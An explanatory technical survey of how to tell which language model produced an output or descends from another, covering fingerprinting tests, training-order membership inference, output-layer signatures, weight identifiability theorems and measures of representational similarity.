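Meng and colleagues get more information from a single request by asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355. They collected 5,036 answers from 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and trained a classifier on how often each integer appeared and which integers followed which. The classifier identified the right model for 92.7% of the test answers. When it combined four answers from the same model, accuracy was 97.1%, and in every remaining error it mistook one model for another from the same developer.

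The sequence has to be long, since a classifier given only the first 32 integers was right about half the time. The method also can't recognise a model outside the 51. The researchers didn't control system prompts, sampling settings or reasoning modes, so the classifier may partly have learned how each service was set up.

### Is it a derivative of a given model?

Fine-tuned models normally keep the tokenizer of the model they come from, so a tester can start by comparing tokenizers. Many services report each prompt's token count. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a score that compares two services' counts for 30 texts in several languages and formats. For each text, the tester subtracts one service's count from the other's, and the score is the share of texts with the most common difference. If one service counts 6, 11, 15 and 20 tokens for four texts and the other counts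 26, 31, 35 and 41, the differences are 20, 20, 20 and 21, so the score is 0.75. The constant difference of 20 could come from a hidden system prompt.

A score of 1 suggests a shared tokenizer, but separately trained models, such as the Pythia models, can share one too.

#### Comparison with control models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare what the models predict. They test whether a suspect agrees with a candidate parent more often than it agrees with a set of control models, which serve as the reference set. The tester needs only the first token of each answer:

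1. Draw random short prompts, and leave out any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Give every prompt to the suspect, the candidate and the controls, and record each model's most probable next token.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the candidate, $\mu$, and with each control, $\mu_i$.
4. Test whether $\mu$ is significantly higher than every $\mu_i$.

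For the last step, the researchers use a z-test. With $T$ prompts and $\bar\mu$ as the average of the two shares, a standard form of it is

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}.$$

Several comparisons give several chances of a lucky result, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05 divided by the number of controls, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Suppose that a suspect agrees with the candidate on 460 of 1,000 prompts, and that there are three controls:

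| Control | Prompts on which it agrees with the suspect | p-value | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 300 | Below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 370 | 0.00002 | 0.025 |
| A | 400 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

All three comparisons pass, so the suspect counts as a derivative. If control A had agreed on 430 prompts, the p-value would have been 0.09 and the test would have been inconclusive. But if the agreement rates stayed at 46% and 43% with 3,000 prompts, the p-value would be 0.01 and the suspect would count as a derivative. More prompts make a small gap significant whether or not derivation caused it.

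Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect in their results. They ran the test on more than 600 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. In the table, precision is the share of the test's parent matches that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Models | Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
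| General-purpose models with 1 to 4 billion weights | 500 | 100% | 81% |
| Same | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| Varied models with under 1 billion weights | 500 | 95% | 56% |
| Same | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

In these runs, the test had to pick the parent from all the base models in the benchmark. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%, because a false positive could then occur only if the test wrongly picked that model.

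The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the general-purpose models and below 10% for the varied ones, which included medical and coding models. A coding model agrees more with any other coding model than with a general chatbot, so if the controls include no coding models, the tester will mistake a shared subject for shared ancestry.

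The 5% significance level accounts only for chance in drawing the prompts, not for the possibility that the candidate and the suspect learned from similar text while none of the controls did. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can produce false positives. By the reasoning about reference sets, ranking ahead of ten unrelated controls can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%, however many prompts the tester uses.

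#### Shared mistakes

Competent models agree on many prompts simply because they answer correctly, so *Stemma* compares models on questions that the source model gets wrong. The name comes from textual scholarship, where editors trace inherited variants to work out which manuscripts descend from which.

The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Each question has four options, and the source model answers it four times with the options in different positions. The researchers keep a question only if the source consistently prefers the same wrong option by a wide margin and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. They then give the suspect model the best 40 questions, again with four arrangements of the options. The score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's wrong answer.

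In one example, selecting the questions made it easier to distinguish a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched its base model's choice on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. On 40 selected questions, the matches were 39 and 10, respectively. Guessing among four options would give 10 matches on average.

The test's AUROC was 0.967 across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it recognised 87.8% of related ones, a likelihood ratio of about 88. That ratio applies to other suspect models only if unrelated models in general match as rarely as those in the benchmark, whose models come from just seven groups.

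On the same benchmark, Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUROC of only 0.556. Much of the gap came from prompt format, since the original base models received plain text while many suspects received the same text inside a chat template. When every model received plain text, their test reached 0.988 and *Stemma* 0.965, although *Stemma* still recognised more related pairs at the 1% threshold. Comparing chosen options is therefore mainly an advantage when the tester can't control how a service wraps its prompts. *Stemma*'s AUROC was 0.995 with various system prompts, sampling settings and other deployment changes.

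The tester needs the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text output from the suspect model. An outsider can therefore run the test on a closed chatbot if the suspected source is an open model.

A high score does not prove that two models share weights. A distilled model can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge, and the benchmark counts it as a relative of that teacher. The researchers advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

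### Does it carry the trace of one training run?

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, report that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. TokenPrint's scores for the Pythia models also suggest this. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test avoids the problem by looking for a trace of the order in which the candidate's developer presented the training text, rather than measuring how similar two models are.

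Language models tend to memorize text better when it appears late in training. Later text weakens the memory of earlier text without erasing it. A model derived from another should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to text from late in the original model's training run than to text from early in it.

The tester takes a sample of training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with $t_i$ as the position of example $x_i$ in the training run, and obtains the probability $\mu(x_i)$ that the suspect gives to each. The statistic is

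$$\phi=\rho\big(\{\log\mu(x_i)\},\{t_i\}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the probabilities rise in exactly the training order and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

#### Why the shuffle matters

Developers usually shuffle their training text at random. Suppose a developer shuffles four documents into the order A, B, C, D. If the suspect model is independent of this training run, all 24 possible orders were equally likely, whatever text the suspect learned from. The chance that the probabilities it assigns to the documents rise in the developer's order is therefore 1/24, or 4.2%.

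This remains true if the suspect's developer trained on the same four documents. The suspect may give document D the highest probability because D is short and simple, but the shuffle was random, so D was as likely to come first as last. Shared training data can raise the probability of every document without linking those probabilities to one developer's random order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues make each further comparison by shuffling a list again, whereas a test with reference models needs another trained model each time. They can therefore calculate extremely small p-values, and they don't need to assume that the suspect model resembles any set of reference models.

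The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1 for a model tested on its own training data. But with a million examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

#### Results with access to the suspect

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two open model families whose developers have published their training data. They obtained p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six. Three of the six, all small Pythia derivatives, gave p-values above $10^{-5}$. Further training had hidden the trace in these three, but it had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

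The method also distinguished two Pythia models of the same size trained on nearly identical text. The one trained in the tested order showed a clear correlation, while the other showed almost none. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

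The suspect's token probabilities make the test easier, but the researchers could also estimate them from the tokens a model returned. The test also needs the candidate's training data in its training order, which is harder to get because most companies keep it private. The candidate's developer can run the test internally, or publish the order of a small part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check the result.

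A small p-value is strong evidence against independence from the training run, but a student trained from fresh weights on the candidate's answers also depends on that run. The next experiments show that a model's text carries some trace of its training order, so a student trained on enough of that text might pick up the trace. The derivatives in the experiments were all fine-tuned or merged models, so we can't tell from the results how likely this is.

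#### How much text an observer needs

Sometimes an observer has only text, such as the posts of a suspected bot, and can't send prompts. Of two methods for this case, the one that takes less compute looks for sequences of eight tokens that also occur in the training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. It needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After the model was trained further, for a tenth as many steps as before, the median was still 0.044 with 19.2 million tokens.

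The other method needs far less text but much more computation. The developer starts from a version saved late in training and repeats the last stage several times, with the same data in a new order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies.

In tests with very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. Other tests used three published versions of OLMo 2 whose last training stage differed only in the order of the data. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the models with 1 billion weights and 0.001 for those with 7 billion. These p-values are approximate, and the results varied widely, partly because each test had only two models for comparison. In the small models, the method lost power once the suspect had been fine-tuned on as many documents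 as 1% of the original training set.

### Does it carry the geometry of one output layer?

If a service returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities), a tester can look for a pattern that depends on the weights in the model's last layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that a model's outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape identifies the model.

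The logits lie on an ellipse because many models rescale their final activations to a fixed length, which puts them on the surface of a sphere. The output layer then multiplies the activations by a matrix to produce the logits, and this stretches the sphere into an ellipse.

A toy network has two final activations, $a$ and $b$, which it always rescales so that $a^2+b^2=2$. Its three tokens have the logits $3a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Log-probabilities equal the logits minus a common constant, so subtracting one from another gives the same result as subtracting their logits. The second minus the third is $-a$, and the first minus the third is $2a-b$. If a service's log-probabilities give $-1$ and $1$ for these differences, then $a=1$ and $b=1$, which satisfies $a^2+b^2=2$. If they give $-1$ and $2$, then $a=1$ and $b=0$, so $a^2+b^2=1$ and the output can't have come from this network.

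Real models have thousands of final activations, so an output from a different network is extremely unlikely to fall on a model's ellipse by accident. Training another model on the same text doesn't give it the same ellipse. Neither does training it to imitate the first model, since a student can come close to its teacher's probabilities without matching the ellipse exactly. Each output carries the signature, and the tester doesn't need to know the prompt.

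Someone who has the weights can read the ellipse from them, but a forger without the weights would have to reconstruct it from outputs. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ free coefficients, or about 8.4 million for $d=4{,}096$. The paper reconstructs the ellipses of small models but finds this infeasible for models of the size companies deploy. It proposes that a provider share the ellipse with a trusted verifier, who could use it like a secret key to check where an output came from.

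The signature is limited evidence of ancestry because it depends only on the end of the network. A fine-tuned copy with an unchanged output layer could match as well as the original does. If fine-tuning changed that layer, the copy has a different ellipse, so a failed match doesn't rule out ancestry. The test also can't be used on services that return only text.

### Ignoring a model's settings or detecting them

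A test of ancestry should give the same result regardless of system prompt, temperature or quantization, but a regulator who has approved one configuration of a chatbot needs a test that detects changes to these settings. Richardeau and colleagues give the example of "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to stop them from refusing harmful requests. LLMmap, a fingerprinting method designed to recognise altered copies, generally identified these models as the originals.

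Their own method, FLIPS, asks a model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". In most cases, the model gives one word at least twice the probability of the other at more than three quarters of the steps. The sequence therefore reflects the model and its settings more than it reflects chance. FLIPS turns each sequence into zeros and ones, then gives a classifier 57 statistics calculated from it, many of them from a standard suite for checking random number generators.

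The researchers built 237 instances from 25 open models by varying the temperature, the system prompt and the quantization, and by adding abliterated versions. FLIPS correctly identified an instance from 32 of its answers 77% of the time. LLMmap, which they retrained for the same task, reached at most 33%. FLIPS almost never confused one underlying model with another, and most of its errors were about the system prompt or the quantization.

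Recognising an instance outside the list was much harder. When the researchers withheld 10% of the instances, FLIPS flagged 41% of the answers from those instances as new, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Most of the withheld instances differed from a known one in a single setting.

The table compares the tests. A positive result means a difference from the reference in model equality testing and a match in the other tests.

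| Test | What the tester needs | What it measures | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from the service and a trusted reference | Discrepancy between two sets of answers | Whether another model, quantization or a setting caused the difference |
| One-word answers | Short answers from the service and a trusted reference | Distance between answer distributions | Whether it is the same model or a close relative |
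| Integer sequences | One long answer, and examples from every listed model | Frequencies and order of integers | Whether the source is a model outside the list |
| Control models | First tokens from the suspect, the candidate and the controls | Excess agreement with the candidate | Whether similar training data caused the agreement |
| *Stemma* | Text from the suspect, token probabilities from the source | Shared wrong choices | Whether the suspect is a distilled student |
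| Training order | The candidate's ordered training data, and probabilities or text from the suspect | Correlation with the training order | Whether the trace came through weights or through the candidate's answers |
| Ellipse signature | Log-probabilities from the suspect and the candidate's ellipse | Fit to the ellipse | Whether the rest of the network is unchanged |
| FLIPS | Text from the suspect, and examples from every listed instance | Deviations from randomness | Whether it is an unlisted instance that differs in one setting |

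The two kinds of test can be useful together. Suppose a service claims to run an open model, and its answers match that model's on *Stemma*'s questions but fail model equality testing. The service is then more likely to be running an altered copy of the model than an unrelated one, and the customer has reason to ask about quantization, fine-tuning or a hidden system prompt.

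## Whether the same behaviour implies the same inner workings

An output test covers only the prompts that the tester sends. Even a network's exact output for every possible input wouldn't fully determine its weights, because different weights can compute the same function.

### Reordering and rescaling units

A common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds a constant called a bias. It outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input $x$, two such units and one output:

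$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

One unit has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2. The other has an input weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 4. If $x$ is 2, the units output 6 and 1, so the network outputs $2\cdot 6+4\cdot 1=16$.

If we swap the two units, the stored input weights change from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and the output weights from (2, 4) to (4, 2). The network still adds the same two terms, so its output is the same for every $x$.

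We can also change the input weight from 3 to 6 and the output weight from 2 to 1. For $x=2$, the unit then outputs 12 instead of 6, but the network multiplies this by 1 instead of 2, so the total is still 16. We can multiply the input weight by any positive factor and divide the output weight by the same factor, as long as we also multiply the unit's bias by that factor.

A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each unit can be scaled in infinitely many ways. Two files of weights can therefore look unrelated but compute the same function, so a method for comparing weights has to allow for reordering and rescaling. Neither affects ancestry, since a copy with reordered units still descends from the original.

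### What the whole function reveals

The function does reveal a lot about the weights. A graph of $f$ is flat for negative $x$, has a slope of 6 between 0 and 1, and has a slope of 10 above 1. Each bend shows where a unit switches on. The slope increases by the product of that unit's input and output weights, which is 6 at the first bend and 4 at the second. The graph can't show whether the 6 is $3\times 2$ or $6\times 1$, or which unit comes first in the file.

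Identifiability theorems give conditions under which nothing else remains unknown. The early ones concern units with a smooth, S-shaped response. In 1992, Sussmann gave conditions under which such a network's weights are unique if the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller version of it computes the same function (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*).

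The network has to be minimal because otherwise different weights can produce the same behaviour. If two units have the same input weights and bias, they always give the same output, so only the sum of their output weights matters. Output weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 4, and a single unit with an output weight of 5 could replace both.

Some of the early results apply only to networks with a single hidden layer, as Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) note in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*. Fefferman and Markel (1994), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, covered deeper networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response. If two such networks have the same output and meet certain conditions, which almost all do, their weights are the same apart from the order of the units and some reversed signs. Rolnick and Körding (2019),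 in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended the idea of finding the bends to ReLU networks with many layers. In a network with two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line through the plane of possible inputs. A unit in a later layer switches on along a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Query the network at points along a straight path, and narrow down the places where the slope of the output changes.
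2. Query more points around each of these places to find the direction of the boundary there.
3. Check which boundaries continue without a bend. These belong to the first layer, and their equations give its weights up to scale.
4. Follow the remaining boundaries and measure how sharply they bend at each crossing, which gives the weights of the later layers.

Rolnick and Körding prove that this algorithm recovers the architecture and the weights up to order and scale, except for networks that random weights would almost never produce. The network has to be fully connected, meaning every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The function also has to change slope at every boundary, and the boundaries of any two connected units have to cross. In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer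 networks, with very small errors. Most of the layers had only ten units.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, consider architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. For each such architecture, they construct a network for which almost any other network with the same architecture and function must have the same weights, up to order and scale. The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network has this property.

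Grillo and Montúfar show that almost every ReLU architecture, including any with at least two units in the input and every hidden layer, has a region of weight settings that the function determines in this way. But they also find regions where quite different weights compute the same function, even though the network is minimal. Rolnick and Körding describe a simple way a weight can be undetermined. If a unit is always off when a certain unit in the layer before it is on, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output. When *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) appeared, there was still no general description of such cases for networks with more than one hidden layer.

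These theorems can show that two models' weights are equal, but not where the weights came from. The student that starts from fresh random weights could, in principle, learn to match its teacher perfectly. If the two have the same architecture and the function determines the weights, the student would then have its teacher's weights, apart from order and scale, but it would still not descend from the teacher. A real training run is unlikely to produce a perfect match, so in practice identical weights are very strong evidence of copying.

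### How far a sample of text falls short

The conditions of these theorems are very different from those of a chat with a language model. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm finds a bend by changing the input in smaller and smaller steps, but a user can't do this with text because there is nothing between the tokens "cat" and "dog".

The algorithm also needs exact outputs and fails with added noise. A chatbot returns tokens drawn at random, so the observer has to estimate each probability from many draws. If a token has a probability of 0.44 in one context, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 246,000 draws.

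Size is another obstacle. Rolnick and Körding expect that recovering the first layer of a network with equally wide layers would take slightly more queries than there are weights. If the same were true of a whole language model, recovering Llama 3.1 405B would take hundreds of billions of queries, each with an exact answer. Language models are also transformers rather than fully connected ReLU networks, and according to Grillo and Montúfar, researchers have only started to classify the symmetries of transformers.

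*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) examines when a finite number of inputs is enough to determine the weights. This is closer to an observer's situation, but the analysis still assumes exact numerical outputs. Log-probabilities give an observer more information than text alone, as the ellipse signature shows, but that signature covers only the end of the network.

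### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, so results about nearly equal distributions are more useful. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly the same outputs can still have dissimilar internal representations.

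They study models that calculate the probability of token $y$ after context $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's final representation of the context, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a list of the same length that the output layer stores for the token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the token's logit. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form.

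If two such models give every token the same probability in every context, a single invertible matrix $A$ turns one model's representations into the other's, so that $f(x)=A\,f'(x)$ for every context $x$. The matrix can rotate, stretch or skew all the representations together, but it can't move the representation of one context independently of the others.

This result, which Nielsen and colleagues take from earlier work, requires the representations and the tokens' lists to use all $M$ dimensions. The researchers expect language models to meet this condition easily, because a model such as GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The result covers only the final representation, not how the earlier layers produce it.

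#### A small example

The guarantee no longer holds when the distributions are only nearly equal. A small version of Nielsen and colleagues' construction has two dimensions and four tokens. Model 1 places the tokens' vectors a quarter turn apart around a circle, in the order "cat", "dog", "car", "bus". Model 2 uses the order "cat", "car", "dog", "bus". In both models, the representation of a context points in the same direction as the vector of the token that should come next.

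Suppose that the representations have length 1 and the tokens' lists have length $\rho$. The right token then has a logit of $\rho$, its two neighbours on the circle have logits of 0, and the token on the opposite side has a logit of $-\rho$. With $\rho=3$, the models give these probabilities in a context where "cat" should come next:

| Token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 90.7% | 90.7% |
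| dog | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| car | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| bus | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence between the models is 0.19 bits. If $\rho$ rises to 10, both models give "cat" a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence falls to 0.0007 bits. The other three contexts have the same divergences.

The representations don't change when $\rho$ does, and no matrix turns one model's representations into the other's. In model 2, the representations of the "cat" and "dog" contexts point in opposite directions. Any matrix keeps opposite directions opposite, but in model 1 these two representations are at right angles.

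Nielsen and colleagues measured this effect in simulated models. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a matrix maps one set of representations to the other, never exceeded 0.001.

The models can differ this much because KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable tokens. Often only a few next tokens are plausible, and two models can agree almost perfectly on those while arranging everything else differently. Distillation therefore doesn't guarantee that a student's representations will be similar to its teacher's, even if it closely matches the teacher's probabilities.

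Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed almost equally well without having similar output distributions.

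#### A stricter distance

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between distributions that does guarantee similar representations. They call it the log-likelihood variance distance. For models $p$ and $p'$, one of its main terms is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}.$$

This term measures how much the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for token $y$ varies across contexts. The divisor $\psi(y)$, which puts the models on a common scale, is the standard deviation, over contexts, of the difference between the log-probability of $y$ and that of a fixed comparison token. The distance is the largest of several such terms, calculated over tokens and over contexts.

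The stricter distance gives improbable tokens as much weight as probable ones. In the example with four tokens, the log ratio of the probability of "dog" to that of "car" in the "cat" context is $\rho$ in model 1 and $-\rho$ in model 2. The gap between them, $2\rho$, grows as the KL divergence shrinks. In the simulation, the stricter distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

If the distance between two models is at most $\epsilon$ and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 0.00012. The CIFAR-10 networks had only two dimensions, so their limit was 0.25, but the distance between them was about 1.55.

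An observer would have little chance of measuring this distance for a chatbot, because it requires the log-probabilities of nearly every token in the vocabulary. A token with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million samples.

Training may still make networks more alike than the theory requires. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of several widths, up to 20 of each, from different random starts. The wider networks had more similar distributions, by the stricter measure, and more similar representations. This suggests that large models might become alike inside for reasons other than copying.

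### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who have access to two models' activations can compare them directly. A widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares the two models' tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, for the same inputs. Researchers subtract each unit's average activation from its column, which is the "centring", and calculate

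$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear version, which is the simplest. It is 1 if the tables differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no column of one is correlated with any column of the other. Reordering the units doesn't affect it, and the models can have different numbers of units.

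In the example with four tokens, the tables have one row each for the "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" contexts:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\\1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $Y^{\top}X$ add up to 4. Both $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ have 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of $\sqrt8$. CKA is therefore 4/8, or 0.5, even though the KL divergence between the two models can be as close to zero as we like.

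Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' representations are, can be low even when the models behave identically. If we stretch model 1's representations to ten times their width and shrink the tokens' output vectors to compensate, every output probability stays the same, but the CKA between the original and stretched versions is only 0.71.

CKA can also be high for models that are mostly different, because directions with large variation dominate the score. Suppose that two models' activations each vary along eleven directions. The models share one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, while the other ten each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated between the models. With enough inputs, CKA is $100^2/(100^2+10)$, or about 0.999.

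A high CKA score doesn't establish that models learned anything similar. In a comparison of language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Treating a CKA of 0.8 as a sign of shared weights would therefore have matched untrained models. Much of the similarity came from the architecture, and training made the models less alike.

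### The clock and the pizza

Representations are only part of a mechanism, and researchers can fully work out the rest only for very small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock, but with 59 hours instead of 12.

Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add numbers arranged like this. On an ordinary clock, the hours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

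- **Clock:** The network adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.
- **Pizza:** The network takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices.

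The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different tokens. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units can calculate.

If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ these logits:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

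The clock and pizza logits are both normally highest for the right answer, but the pizza logits shrink when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

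The researchers identified the methods by the traces each would leave. In the pizza method, a small change to either number's position affects the output in the same way, so the two gradients (the directions in which the output is most sensitive) should match. The gradients were 99% similar in a network without adjustable attention and 33% similar in a standard one. When the researchers isolated single circles in the network without adjustable attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

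Both networks gave the right answer every time, so an observer who saw only the answers couldn't have told them apart. Their output distributions differed, though, and an observer who saw the logits could have noticed the difference for numbers far apart. Other networks used still other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves.

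#### One method or two?

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network, though they differ in the details, carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and analysed together all the units that use the same circle. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in what these units receive, and the inputs formed the same filled disc. The pizza method produces this pattern because midpoints lie inside the circle, whereas a true clock would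 place every input on the edge.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They did find a different shape, a torus, in a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have strong evidence about the first layer, because it comes from the same trained networks. But the gradients that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ between the two networks, so whether the mechanisms are the same depends partly on how much detail a description of a mechanism should include. Neither network got its weights from the other, so separate training produced either two mechanisms that give the same answers, as Zhong and colleagues argue, or the same mechanism twice, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue.

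### Whether separately trained models converge

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues present their result as a defence of universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits (groups of units that carry out a task together). If universality is true, studying the inner workings of one model should also help researchers understand others.

Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models become more alike inside as they get better at their tasks, even when they differ in architecture, training data and objective. This includes models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. The proposed explanation is that all these models learn from data about the same world and approach a single accurate representation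 of it. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

Part of the evidence comes from measuring how many neighbours inputs share across two models. For each input, researchers find the inputs with the closest representations in one model and count how many are also among the closest in the other. For instance, sentences about cats might be closest to sentences about kittens and dogs in both models.

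#### Replies from 2026

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Larger models can score higher by chance, and so can pairs of models when researchers search many layers for a match. To calibrate the scores, Gröger's team shuffled the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, then measured the scores that chance alone produced.

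After calibration, CKA no longer rose much with model size, but the overlap between models' neighbours still did. As models get larger, they seem to become more alike in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in the distances between those inputs. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian view.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) questions the first half of this result. It shows that the rise in CKA can disappear depending on how researchers calibrate a maximum over layers. It therefore remains open whether models also converge in their overall geometry.

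*Convergence Without Understanding*, which compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, attributes the similarity between models to the statistics of language and the transformer architecture. It argues that models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models. In three of them, concepts that often occur together formed clear clusters, but synonyms that look different on the page did so only in Mistral. This result fits the view that the similarity comes from shared patterns in the training text better than the view that models share a deep grasp of meaning, although the paper leaves the question open.

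*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that models represent the same reality. This objection applies to the Platonic claim but not to claims about ancestry, because structures can be similar whatever they represent.

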